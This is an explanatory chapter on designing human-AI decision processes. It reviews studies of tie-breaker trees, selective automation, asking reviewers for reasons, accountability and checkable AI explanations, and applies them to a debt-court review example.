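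Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with AI-as-adviser in *Beyond AI advice*, using 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The researchers simulated the procedure by taking answers that people had given without AI, forming every possible pair of people for each case, and calculating what the procedure would have decided. It was more accurate than AI-as-adviser in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (interval 3.73 to 5.27). Ties occurred in 22 percent of cases in the book review dataset and 49 percent in the fake hotel review dataset.

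The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements.

| Right final answers when the first person and the AI disagree | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Advised person | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breaker | 71% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. They adopted correct opposing advice only 34 percent of the time, whereas tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI 71 percent of the time. Overall, these rates mean that advised people settled about 52 percent of disagreements correctly, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Tie-breakers settled about 62 percent correctly, but so would a rule of always siding with the AI. (In four datasets, nobody had recorded what the advised people thought beforehand, so the researchers estimated their switching from a comparison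 group.)

The last column shows the tree's weakness. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers decided against its answer only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for advised people. Tie-breakers never saw the AI's answer, so they were not deferring to it. Cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too, so a second person is likely to make the same mistake. Across all cases, including those without a tie, the tree scored 10.4 points higher than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. The tree scored higher overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

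#### Working out the tree's accuracy

If everyone's errors are independent, the probability that the tree gives the right answer is

pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH,

where pH is the probability that a person is right and pAI the probability that the AI is right. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right.

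In the 100-case example, pH is 0.7 for the person and pAI is 0.8 for the AI. The table compares the tree with an advised person who adopts 34 percent of right advice and rejects 80 percent of wrong advice.

| Source of right answers | Tree | Advised person |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| First person right, AI wrong | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| First person wrong, AI right | 16.8% | 8.2% |
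| Total | 82.6% | 75.4% |

Here the tree scores 82.6 percent and the AI alone scores 80 percent. But people and AIs find many of the same cases hard, so their errors overlap in practice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measures this overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than their accuracies imply and 1 when they always agree. In the paper's model, a kappa of 0.2 between the two people and between the first person and the AI lowers the tree's score to 78.9 percent, just below the AI's.

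In practice too, the tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six of the paper's datasets. It was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions. So the tree is attractive where a person must approve each decision, particularly where an organisation already pays for several opinions, as breast-screening programmes do. Where the AI can decide alone, accuracy gives little reason to prefer the tree.

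#### Why advised people did worse

Berger and colleagues explain the gap with the two quantities from signal detection theory, discrimination and general readiness to accept advice. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, it is best for the person to lean neither towards accepting advice nor towards rejecting it. If the AI is more accurate, even a poor judge of advice can match or beat the tree by accepting advice readily. If the person is more accurate, advice helps only someone who is generally sceptical and can also recognise the few occasions when the AI is right and they are wrong. The model used these quantities and the accuracy of the person and the AI to predict which arrangement would do better, and it was correct in 37 of 41 comparisons.

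In the worked example, the advised person adopts 34 percent of right advice and 20 percent of wrong advice. These rates imply poor discrimination between good and bad advice (a d′ of about 0.43) and a strong tendency to reject advice. With the same d′ but the best possible readiness to accept advice, their score would rise from 75.4 to about 80.4 percent, closing five of the seven points that separate them from the tree. To close the remaining gap, they would need a d′ of about 0.9, roughly twice what people achieved.

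The datasets differ in the same way. On the fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people 51 percent, so people could have matched the tree just by following more of the AI's advice. On the book reviews, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, so people could have matched the tree only by becoming much better at telling which advice to follow. An organisation should find out which problem it has before paying for a second reviewer, because telling people to trust a better AI more costs almost nothing.

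#### Choosing tie-breakers

The comparison somewhat favours the tree over AI-as-adviser, because the tree uses a second person in about a third of cases. Berger and colleagues did not test what two advised people could achieve together. Their tie-breakers also didn't know they were breaking ties. In a real court, someone who receives only disputed files might take more care, and first reviewers might take less care if they know that a colleague will catch some of their mistakes.

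The benefit depends on how accurate the tie-breaker is. In the datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice, even the least accurate third did better with a good tie-breaker than with an AI adviser, gaining 17 points with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third and 9.3 with one from the middle third. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, people of every level did worse than with AI advice. A court with a few experienced attorneys should therefore have junior staff review every file first and give the disputed files to those attorneys.

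The court can also choose which mistakes the tree is likely to make. Many AIs produce a probability, and the organisation decides how high it must be to count as a "yes". If the court sets this threshold so high that the assistant returns "Not Satisfied" whenever there is any doubt, a company usually needs two reviewers to agree before it wins such a case. This protects debtors but creates more ties.

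The rate of disagreement can show whether the answers are still independent. A reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time and an AI that is right 80 percent of the time must disagree on at least 10 percent of cases, even if their errors overlap as much as possible. If the rate falls below that, either the reviewer's or the AI's accuracy has changed, or the reviewer is seeing the AI's answers before giving their own.

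### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Selective automation removes people from the cases where they seem least likely to help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested it on fact-checking. Members of the American public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the internet. GPT-4o, without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so that, for example, about 80 percent of the statements given a probability of 80 percent were true.

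A calibrated probability shows how accurate the AI would be if it decided alone. If it gives a statement an 80 percent chance of being true, answering "true" is right 80 percent of the time, and at 20 percent, answering "false" is right just as often. The designer can compare this with how often people are right when they see the same probability, and automate the cases where people do worse. In a first experiment with 1,501 people, they did worse than the AI alone would have whenever the probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent. At 50 percent, where the AI alone would do no better than chance, people were right 62 percent of the time.

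A second experiment with new participants compared several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Right classifications |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the AI's probability | 74.9% |

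Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than leaving them all to either. But once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This challenges the idea of using AI as an adviser, because people would do better to accept its answer when it is confident, and its advice helps them little when it is unsure. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal statistical rule for combining the AI's probability with people's own assessments could reach 75.3 percent, so asking people for their view on every case would also have gained almost nothing.

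People failed to follow confident advice mainly because they were too sure of themselves. Statements they called certainly false were true 29 percent of the time. Giving their own information its proper weight would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for giving the AI's information its proper weight. An earlier study by the same researchers found that radiologists judged their own information well but gave the AI's too little weight. So persuading people that the AI is accurate may help professionals more than amateurs.

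Selective automation also saved people a lot of time. They spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they judged everything with the AI's help. The average fell to 20 seconds when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest with its help, and to 16 seconds when they judged the rest without it. These last two averages count automated statements as taking no time.

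GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access. The AI alone would be right 86.4 percent of the time. Accuracy would rise only to 86.7 percent if people decided the 13.9 percent of statements on which they were expected to do better than the AI, and would fall to 83.0 percent if they decided every statement with the AI's advice. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The new model is probably more accurate than estimated, because when the researchers examined 20 of its apparent mistakes, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

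The case against assisting people is strong for tasks like this one, but the advice here was only a single number. People could not see why the AI was confident, ask it a question or check a source it had found. If the advice had included evidence they could verify, they might have corrected some of the AI's confident mistakes. Assistance is also still worthwhile where the law rules out automation, as in the debt court, because showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points over working without it.

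Automation also removes the person who might have noticed a confident mistake. If the assistant starts to misread a new kind of bank statement, it may become less accurate but stay just as confident, and no reviewer will see those files. An organisation that automates confident cases therefore needs people to judge a random sample of them without seeing the AI's answer. If answers given a 95 percent probability are right only 85 percent of the time, the AI is deciding cases it should leave to people.

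## Asking people to state their own reasoning

A reviewer who has to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation can still guess, so designers often ask reviewers to state their reasoning as well. "Stating your reasoning" can refer to several different requirements, and evidence that one of them works is not evidence that the others do.

| Requirement | Example from the debt court | Why it might help |
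|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Choose "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" before the recommendation appears | The person forms a view that the advice has not influenced |
| Give reasons | Write down the dates of the last payment and the complaint | Writing exposes a missing step or a careless reading |
| Answer the AI's questions | Say whether the date of the complaint would change the answer | The question draws attention to something the person overlooked |
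| Account to someone else | Explain the decision to a supervising judge | The person expects scrutiny and prepares for it |

A person can meet any of these requirements without meeting the others. Someone can write reasons that nobody reads, or give a judge a fluent explanation of a decision they copied from the screen. If a court introduced all four requirements at once and accuracy rose, the court would not know which of them to keep.

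### Writing down a reason

The clearest evidence that giving reasons helps comes from an experiment that didn't use AI. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, gave 1,748 people in Britain four short questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. One asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The answer is second, but many people say first. One group had to explain each answer in at least one sentence, in a box on the same screen, so they could change the answer while writing.

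People who explained their answers scored 0.40 to 0.47 standard deviations higher than two comparison groups. One group went straight to the questions. The other first wrote a description of an object, to check whether writing alone helped.

Extra time alone did not seem to be enough. Another group told to think for at least 20 seconds about each question did no better than the comparison groups. But 45 percent of them ignored the instruction at least once, so a screen that forced people to wait might still work.

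People who gave explanations spent 250 seconds on the four questions, compared with 77 seconds for those who had only done the writing exercise, a difference of about 43 seconds per question. An attorney with four minutes for a whole file would spend 18 percent of that time on one explanation.

Isler and colleagues also tested a short training exercise on three common errors of reasoning. It raised scores as much as explanations did, but took about three minutes longer than the comparison group's writing exercise. People then answered almost as fast as those without training, so if the benefit lasted, the training would take less time than explanations after about four questions. The experiment measured scores only immediately afterwards, so it is not known whether the benefit would last a week. Combining the training with explanations brought no clear extra benefit.

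This result may not carry over to decisions made with an AI. The questions mostly test careful reading, and participants received no advice. People who see an AI's explanation can repeat its reasons instead of working out their own. Isler and colleagues also suggest that asking for reasons may work partly by making people feel responsible and expect scrutiny, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of giving reasons.

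### Judgements that reasons can make worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked students to taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the trained tasters' ratings, compared with 0.55 for students who only tasted and rated the jams. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

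Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people don't have full access to what drives their preferences. When asked for reasons, they name whatever is plausible and easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then adjust their opinion to fit. Similarly, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) found in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* that people who had described a face were worse at recognising it later.

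The danger is greatest in tasks that people do well without being able to say how, such as judging a taste or recognising a face. It might extend to an experienced radiologist's first impression of a scan, though neither study tested that. The danger is much smaller for the four-year limit on debts, where the reasons people would write down are the facts that decide the question. Before asking for reasons, an organisation could ask several of its best people to explain the same ten decisions. If they agree on the decisions but give unrelated reasons, the task may be one they do well without being able to say how.

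Having to justify a decision can also make it worse. Isler and colleagues cite studies in which this happened, especially in settings prone to motivated reasoning, where people look for arguments that support the conclusion they prefer. Someone defending an answer they have just given may do the same to a lesser degree.

### An AI that criticises the person's reasons

An AI can examine people's reasons once they have stated them. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a system that does this and tested it with 402 people. For each of 20 houses, participants judged whether it had sold for a low, medium or high price, ticked the features that supported their choice, and rated their confidence.

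The system uses a statistical model trained on past sales. It first calculates how probable the person's answer is if one knows only the features they ticked. To do this, it fills in the remaining features with thousands of combinations from real sales and averages the model's predictions. Then it changes the person's argument by one feature at a time:

change = P(answer | ticked features and one more) − P(answer | ticked features)

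Suppose someone says "high" because the house is large and has a good kitchen. From these features alone, the model might give "high" a probability of 60 percent. If adding the fact that the house was 70 years old lowers this to 45 percent, the change is 15 percentage points. The system treats any change of more than 4 points in either direction as a gap in the argument. It also checks for ticked features that weaken the person's case, meaning that the answer is more probable without them, and for conflicts, which are sets of features that give a different price category a probability above chance.

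For each problem, the person first states how much the change would alter their own confidence. The system then shows them the model's estimate and the figure from actual sales, and they can revise their answer. The system never shows which price category the model predicts.

The trial compared this critique with three alternatives. One group had no AI, another saw the model's recommendation with its confidence and an explanation, and a third saw the model's evidence for and against each price category but no recommendation. The groups with AI judged five houses alone, then ten with help, then five more alone. The model was right 80 percent of the time on the ten houses they judged with its help.

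| | Plain recommendation | AI critique |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched a wrong prediction (overreliance) | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Final answer differed from a right prediction (underreliance) | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Switched to the model's prediction after first disagreeing | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Mental demand, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.33 | 3.89 |

The differences in overreliance and underreliance are both statistically significant, but largely because people agreed with the model less often overall with the critique. They became only slightly better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Discrimination (d′), calculated from these averages, is 0.39 with plain recommendations and 0.47 with the critique.

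Out of 100 houses, the critique would prevent at most 2.5 errors on the 20 that the model gets wrong, but would add about 6.3 errors on the 80 that it gets right. Even if people were right whenever they departed from a wrong prediction, the critique would improve accuracy only if the model were wrong on more than about 38 percent of houses. The observed difference in accuracy between the two groups was not significant.

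"Overreliance" also has an odd meaning here, because people who received the critique never saw the model's prediction and so could not follow it in the ordinary sense. The 54.3 percent figure includes every final answer that matched a hidden wrong prediction, even when people made the mistake by themselves. A natural baseline would be how often people without any AI made the same mistakes as the model, but Tian and colleagues compare reliance only among the groups that had AI.

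The trial does not test whether people should have to give reasons, because every group, including the one without AI, had to select evidence for its answer. All the groups with AI also answered before they got any help. The groups differed in whether an AI then criticised their reasons, recommended an answer or laid out evidence.

Showing people the evidence for and against each category significantly raised their accuracy compared with having no AI, as plain recommendations did, but the critique did not. People who saw this evidence switched to the model's hidden prediction in 39 percent of disagreements, almost as often as people who saw the prediction itself. They could probably tell from the balance of evidence which answer the model had predicted. Hiding the recommendation but showing such evidence therefore does not guarantee that people judge independently.

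The critique had no significant effect on how well people later judged houses on their own, although judging five houses before and five after is a rough measure of learning. Of the 102 people who gave a usable answer, 75 said they would have preferred plain recommendations and 22 preferred the critique. One person wrote, "It gave too much info and that confused me."

Overreliance fell significantly only among people who said they knew the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a university degree. This may be because people need some knowledge to use the critique. But the researchers compared many subgroups, so some such differences will appear by chance.

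#### Comments on an investment plan

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, tested AI criticism of reasons that people wrote in their own words. Its 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, managed an imaginary portfolio of funds. Each used two assistants based on GPT-4o, in random order. RecommendAI proposed trades at the press of a button. ExtendAI asked people to write down which trades they planned and why, then inserted comments into their text about risks and gaps they had missed.

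| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said the AI gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |

People spent about half of their time with ExtendAI writing the plan. Afterwards, 23 percent of their trades were ones they had not planned, while 45 percent of the trades made with RecommendAI came from its recommendations. So people made more of the decision themselves with ExtendAI, but fewer of them got new ideas from it.

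It is unclear whether asking for a written plan led to better decisions. Portfolios became slightly more evenly spread across countries with ExtendAI and across industries with RecommendAI. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, and Reicherts and colleagues did not test them for significance. The researchers had also invented the future prices, so satisfaction with the result is weak evidence of how good a decision was. For an organisation, the most useful finding is probably that asking for a written plan doubled the time taken.

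### Questions in place of explanations

An AI can ask questions without knowing anything about the person's reasoning. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested such questions with 204 people who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. The AI asked people whether the conclusion followed from the reason, instead of telling them that it did not. People who got these questions were better at spotting flawed statements than both people who got no feedback and people who got ordinary explanations from a system that was always right.

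This is encouraging because turning an explanation into a question takes almost no work. But a question's usefulness still depends on the AI asking about the right thing. Tian and colleagues object that such questions lead people along the AI's line of reasoning and leave their own unexamined. In the debt court, a question about whether the payment date supports "Satisfied" would not help a reviewer who had misread the date of the complaint. Also, a test in which the AI is always right can't show whether questions help people catch an AI's mistakes.

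The wording of the question seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, an AI supplied a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans. Before giving final feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

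People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, but they did not do significantly better than people who had no prompt. People who answered both kinds of question gave them the highest ratings for helpfulness, but did not catch significantly more errors than the other groups.

The paper's figures on accuracy contradict each other. In the raw data, people prompted to look for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, they gave the least accurate, at 33 percent compared with 52 percent for people without a prompt. The model reverses the order of all four groups, and it also makes the faulty drafts look easier to judge than the sound ones, the opposite of the raw data. The model's figures are most likely error rates, which would make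 accuracy 67 percent with the assumptions prompt and 48 percent without one. Until Ghosh and colleagues clear this up, the study supports preferring one kind of question over another, but not the claim that either is better than none.

The assumptions prompt and the what-if prompt also concern the AI's reasoning, so a person could answer both well and still have no view of their own about how to do the task. For a wider choice of questions, designers can use the taxonomy in *Questions* (2025), which is inspired by Socratic questioning and intended for a "reflection machine" that questions decision-makers. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends questions as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their actual users.

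### Having to answer to someone else

Accountability here means expecting to have to justify a decision to somebody. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that only particular kinds of accountability make people think more carefully and self-critically. It works best when people learn they will be accountable before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and how people reached the decision than about a particular outcome.

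Each condition removes an easier alternative to careful thought. People who know what the audience thinks can agree with it. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they have already done. An uninformed audience may accept any explanation that sounds good. Lerner and Tetlock also found that more careful thought does not always improve judgement. For instance, people who expect to justify themselves may give weight to irrelevant information to avoid seeming to have ignored it.

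An AI's recommendation makes these conditions harder to meet. Suppose a supervising judge is known to like the assistant. A reviewer who wrongly accepts its answer can say that the system recommended it, while one who wrongly overrides it has no such excuse. Accountability would then increase overreliance. To reduce overreliance, the judge should ask how the reviewer checked the file, both when they agreed with the assistant and when they didn't.

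*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether holding people accountable reduces their errors when they use automated advice. Students flew a simulated aircraft with the help of an automated monitor that sometimes failed. They could miss a problem because the monitor did not report it, or follow the monitor when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Students whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer such errors. What people have to account for therefore matters, and a court that asks its attorneys to explain only how many files they finished is holding them accountable for speed.

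The evidence from professionals is less favourable. *Automation Bias* (1998), an earlier study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found no significant effect when the experimenters made pilots accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Professionals already answer for their work in many ways, so an extra interview may add little.

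#### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, recently responded to AI by requiring a video in which an author explains each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names.

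The rule meets several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Authors know about it in advance, the audience is expert, and the committee has an obvious reason to ask. The rule's weakness is that nobody can question a recording. An author could read out a script that an AI wrote, and a five-minute conversation would reveal this much more easily.

The video also tests whether an author understands a paper, which is different from whether the paper is right. An author can clearly explain a flawed proof, and a computer can confirm a proof that no author could explain. A conference may reasonably want papers to be both correct and understood by their authors, since its members have to build on the work. A court mainly wants correct decisions, so it should value a reviewer's explanation only to the extent that it helps the court reach them.

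It is too early to know what the rule requiring authors to make a video will achieve. It has not kept the number of papers down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, more than twice the roughly 800 of the previous two editions. Even a fall in errors would be hard to attribute to the rule, because there is no comparison group of authors who were exempt from it.

### How to ask, and when

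The system should ask people for their reason before it shows the AI's answer, on the same screen where they enter their own answer, so that writing the reason can still change that answer. It should then save the reason and prevent edits, because if people can rewrite it after seeing the AI's answer, the record no longer shows what they thought beforehand. People should also know from the start of the job that someone will read a sample of their reasons, and what that reader will look for.

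People told to "explain your answer" tend to give general statements such as "the claim meets the requirements". For a task with clear rules, it is better to ask for the facts that decide the question. In the debt court, the screen might have fields for the date of the last payment, the date of the complaint and the page on which each appears. Asking "What would have to be different for you to give the other answer?" also makes people consider the alternative without suggesting that they are wrong. For a task that depends on recognition or taste, it may be worth recording only the person's answer and confidence.

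When the AI disagrees with a person's answer, the person should have to write a line explaining why they switched or kept it. Asking only those who override the AI, as many organisations would be tempted to do, makes accepting its advice less work than rejecting it, so people in a hurry will accept more of it, right or wrong. Asking only those who accept would push them to reject more of it.

Reviewers don't need to explain every case. If each explanation takes 43 extra seconds, asking for one on a fifth of the files would add about nine seconds per file on average. The court could choose those files at random, or ask about the requirements on which reviewers make the most mistakes. If an AI then comments on the reasons, Tian and colleagues suggest lighter versions of their critique, in which the system raises only the most serious problem or lets people skip steps they consider unnecessary.

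None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving reasons before receiving an AI's advice, so an organisation should test it on its own cases. Every reviewer would answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the system would also ask for reasons on a random half of the cases. The evaluator would compare how often reviewers followed right and wrong advice in each half. If reviewers who give reasons follow wrong advice less often and right advice just as often, the reasons are helping. If they follow both less often, they are defending what they wrote.

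### Signs that the reasons are not real

People who rationalise choose an answer first and then look for reasons to support it. Those reasons may be sincere and well written, so their length and fluency don't show whether they led to the answer. Comparing the reasons given for right and wrong answers is more informative. If reviewers who got the four-year limit wrong mention the relevant dates as often as those who got it right, and copy them just as accurately, they are not using the dates to decide. A reason that would fit either answer, such as "based on the documents provided", is another sign of rationalisation.

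A training exercise can test whether reviewers reach a conclusion first and then find reasons for it. The trainer gives all reviewers the same file but, before they write anything, shows half of them "Satisfied" and the other half "Not Satisfied". If each half gives confident reasons for the answer it saw, the reasons came after the conclusion. Afterwards, the trainer should tell everyone that the two halves saw different answers and which answer was correct.

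Pasted AI text leaves different traces. Several reviewers may use the same unusual phrase. A reason may repeat a mistake from the assistant's explanation, such as a wrong page number, or mention a payment that is not in the file. Timing helps too, because a paragraph that appears three seconds after the file opens was not typed by someone who had read the file. Hiding the assistant's explanation until the reviewer has finished prevents copying from the court's own screen, but not from a chatbot in another window.

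None of these traces is proof, because a reviewer may have drafted the text elsewhere or used AI only to tidy up their own notes. The simplest check is to pick a few files each week and ask the reviewer, on the same day and without the assistant, to find the page that decided the case. Someone who wrote the reason themselves should be able to do this in under a minute, even if they worded it badly.

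## Giving people evidence they can check

A reviewer who has already read a 55-page file can find the page that settles the question in under a minute, but someone new to the file has to read through it. An AI can do that search and show the reviewer the passage it found. The passage is checkable evidence because the reviewer can use it to check whether the AI's answer is right without trusting the AI. Most explanations that AI systems give for their answers can't be checked this way.

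### Why most explanations don't improve decisions

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They think explanations often disappoint because they don't allow this. Most explanations describe how the AI arrived at its answer, but an AI can reach a wrong answer for sensible reasons or a right answer for bad ones. After reading such an explanation, the person still has to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the problem themselves.

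Suppose the AI in the maze example listed the features that most influenced its answer, such as the size of the maze and the number of dead ends near the entrance, instead of drawing a path. The list might be accurate, but the person would still have to solve the maze to find out whether there was a way through. Similarly, a court assistant might explain "Satisfied" by listing the company's name, the amount owed and the number of exhibits. The reviewer would learn something about how the assistant reached its answer, but would still not know the date of the last payment.

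Explanations that look alike can differ in whether they let people check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare two that highlight words in a text. When someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, the AI highlights a sentence that gives his birthplace as Ulm, which settles the question if the source is reliable. When someone asks whether a film review is positive, the AI highlights praise for the special effects and says yes, although the review ends by calling the film terrible.

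How much evidence a person needs also depends on the question. One drawn path is enough to show that a maze has a way out, but to check which of three exits is nearest, the person would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this problem.

Some explanations can expose a mistake without proving any answer right. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. Fok and Weld expect such obvious flaws to be rare. Even when a doctor spots one, the AI's diagnosis may still be correct, so the doctor has to diagnose the patient from scratch.

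To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified the explanations used in 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true when people saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence, without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made the classification themselves after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

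Two of those three tasks come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which shows how explanations can do harm. Most earlier experiments had used an AI far more accurate than the participants, so anything that increased people's agreement with it raised their scores. The researchers instead chose cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, even wrong ones.

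### What explanations might teach

An explanation that doesn't help with the current case may still teach a person something useful for later ones. A list of influential features can't settle whether a particular debt is too old, but after seeing these lists for 50 files, a person might notice that the assistant ignores dates on scanned statements. Fok and Weld's argument covers only a single decision considered in isolation. They accept that accurate explanations may help people learn what an AI is good at, and that people might copy useful patterns from an AI that is much better than they are.

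*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) analyses the trade-off between accurate predictions now and learning that improves later ones. In its mathematical model, an algorithm chooses which features of a case a person can consider. It can choose features the person already understands, or more informative ones whose importance the person has yet to learn. The more informative features may make predictions worse at first but better later. The case for choosing them is stronger the more easily people learn and the more weight the designer gives to future decisions. The paper doesn't test this in an experiment, and in practice people will probably learn little from explanations unless they also find out which answers were right.

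Explanations can also help by adding information, even if they don't settle the question. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed data from two earlier studies. People were poor at detecting deception unaided, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little to what they could already see, and their decisions barely improved.

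A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. With only the text, they were right 50.2 percent of the time overall and 45.4 percent on AI-written texts. Explanations from an AI trained on real human decisions raised accuracy on AI-written texts to 60.8 percent, but explanations from an ordinary prompt did not raise it. Some of that gain could be because people became more willing to call any text AI-written.

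*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that feature-based explanations increased overreliance, while example-based explanations helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone. An example gives people something to compare with the case in front of them. So Fok and Weld's rule seems too strict if it means that an explanation must prove the answer, but it is still a good guide to what to show, because people need new information about the case more than they need information about the AI.

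### When a check is worth its cost

Even good evidence takes time to read. The time and effort needed to find out whether an answer is right is its verification cost, and a check is worth making when

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of checking.

Suppose the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, a check finds 80 percent of its errors, and catching an error avoids a loss of $200. A check is then worth 0.10 × 0.80 × $200 = $16 on average. The reviewer should check the answer if checking costs $5, but accept it unchecked if checking costs $25, even though the answer will sometimes be wrong. The same calculation works in minutes or any other unit, as long as the loss and the checking are measured in the same unit.

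| Situation | Chance of error | Chance of finding it | Value of a check | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding passage is on the screen | 10% | 80% | 16 | 5 | Yes |
| The reviewer must search the file | 10% | 80% | 16 | 25 | No |
| The screen lists influential features | 10% | 20% | 4 | 5 | No |
| The passage is on the screen, but the AI is better | 2% | 80% | 3.2 | 5 | No |

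A quoted passage can make an answer worth checking when it otherwise wouldn't be. A list of influential features is just as quick to read, but in this example it reveals too few errors to be worth the time. The last row shows a problem for anyone overseeing a very accurate AI, because checking every answer may stop being worthwhile while some serious errors remain.

The calculation should use the chance of error in the case at hand, not the AI's average error rate. At a cost of 25, a check becomes worthwhile once that chance exceeds about 16 percent, so a reviewer might sensibly search the whole file when the scan is hard to read. The calculation leaves out the chance that a check leads someone to reject a right answer. It also assumes that the person who checks bears the loss from a mistake. In the debt court, the reviewer spends the time but the debtor bears the loss.

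#### Easy mazes and hard biographies

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. They suspected that earlier experiments had found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot.

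In the first study, some people saw only the AI's recommendation and others also saw its path on the maze. The path reduced overreliance in the hard mazes (50 squares wide). It made no clear difference in the easy mazes (10 squares) or the medium ones (25 squares), although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones too. In other studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they took less effort to use. For example, a highlighted path is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up". People also followed fewer wrong recommendations when a correct answer earned them more money.

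These results fit the calculation well, but the mazes made checking unusually reliable. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully would find the mistake. In ordinary use, people can check an AI's explanation carefully and still miss a mistake.

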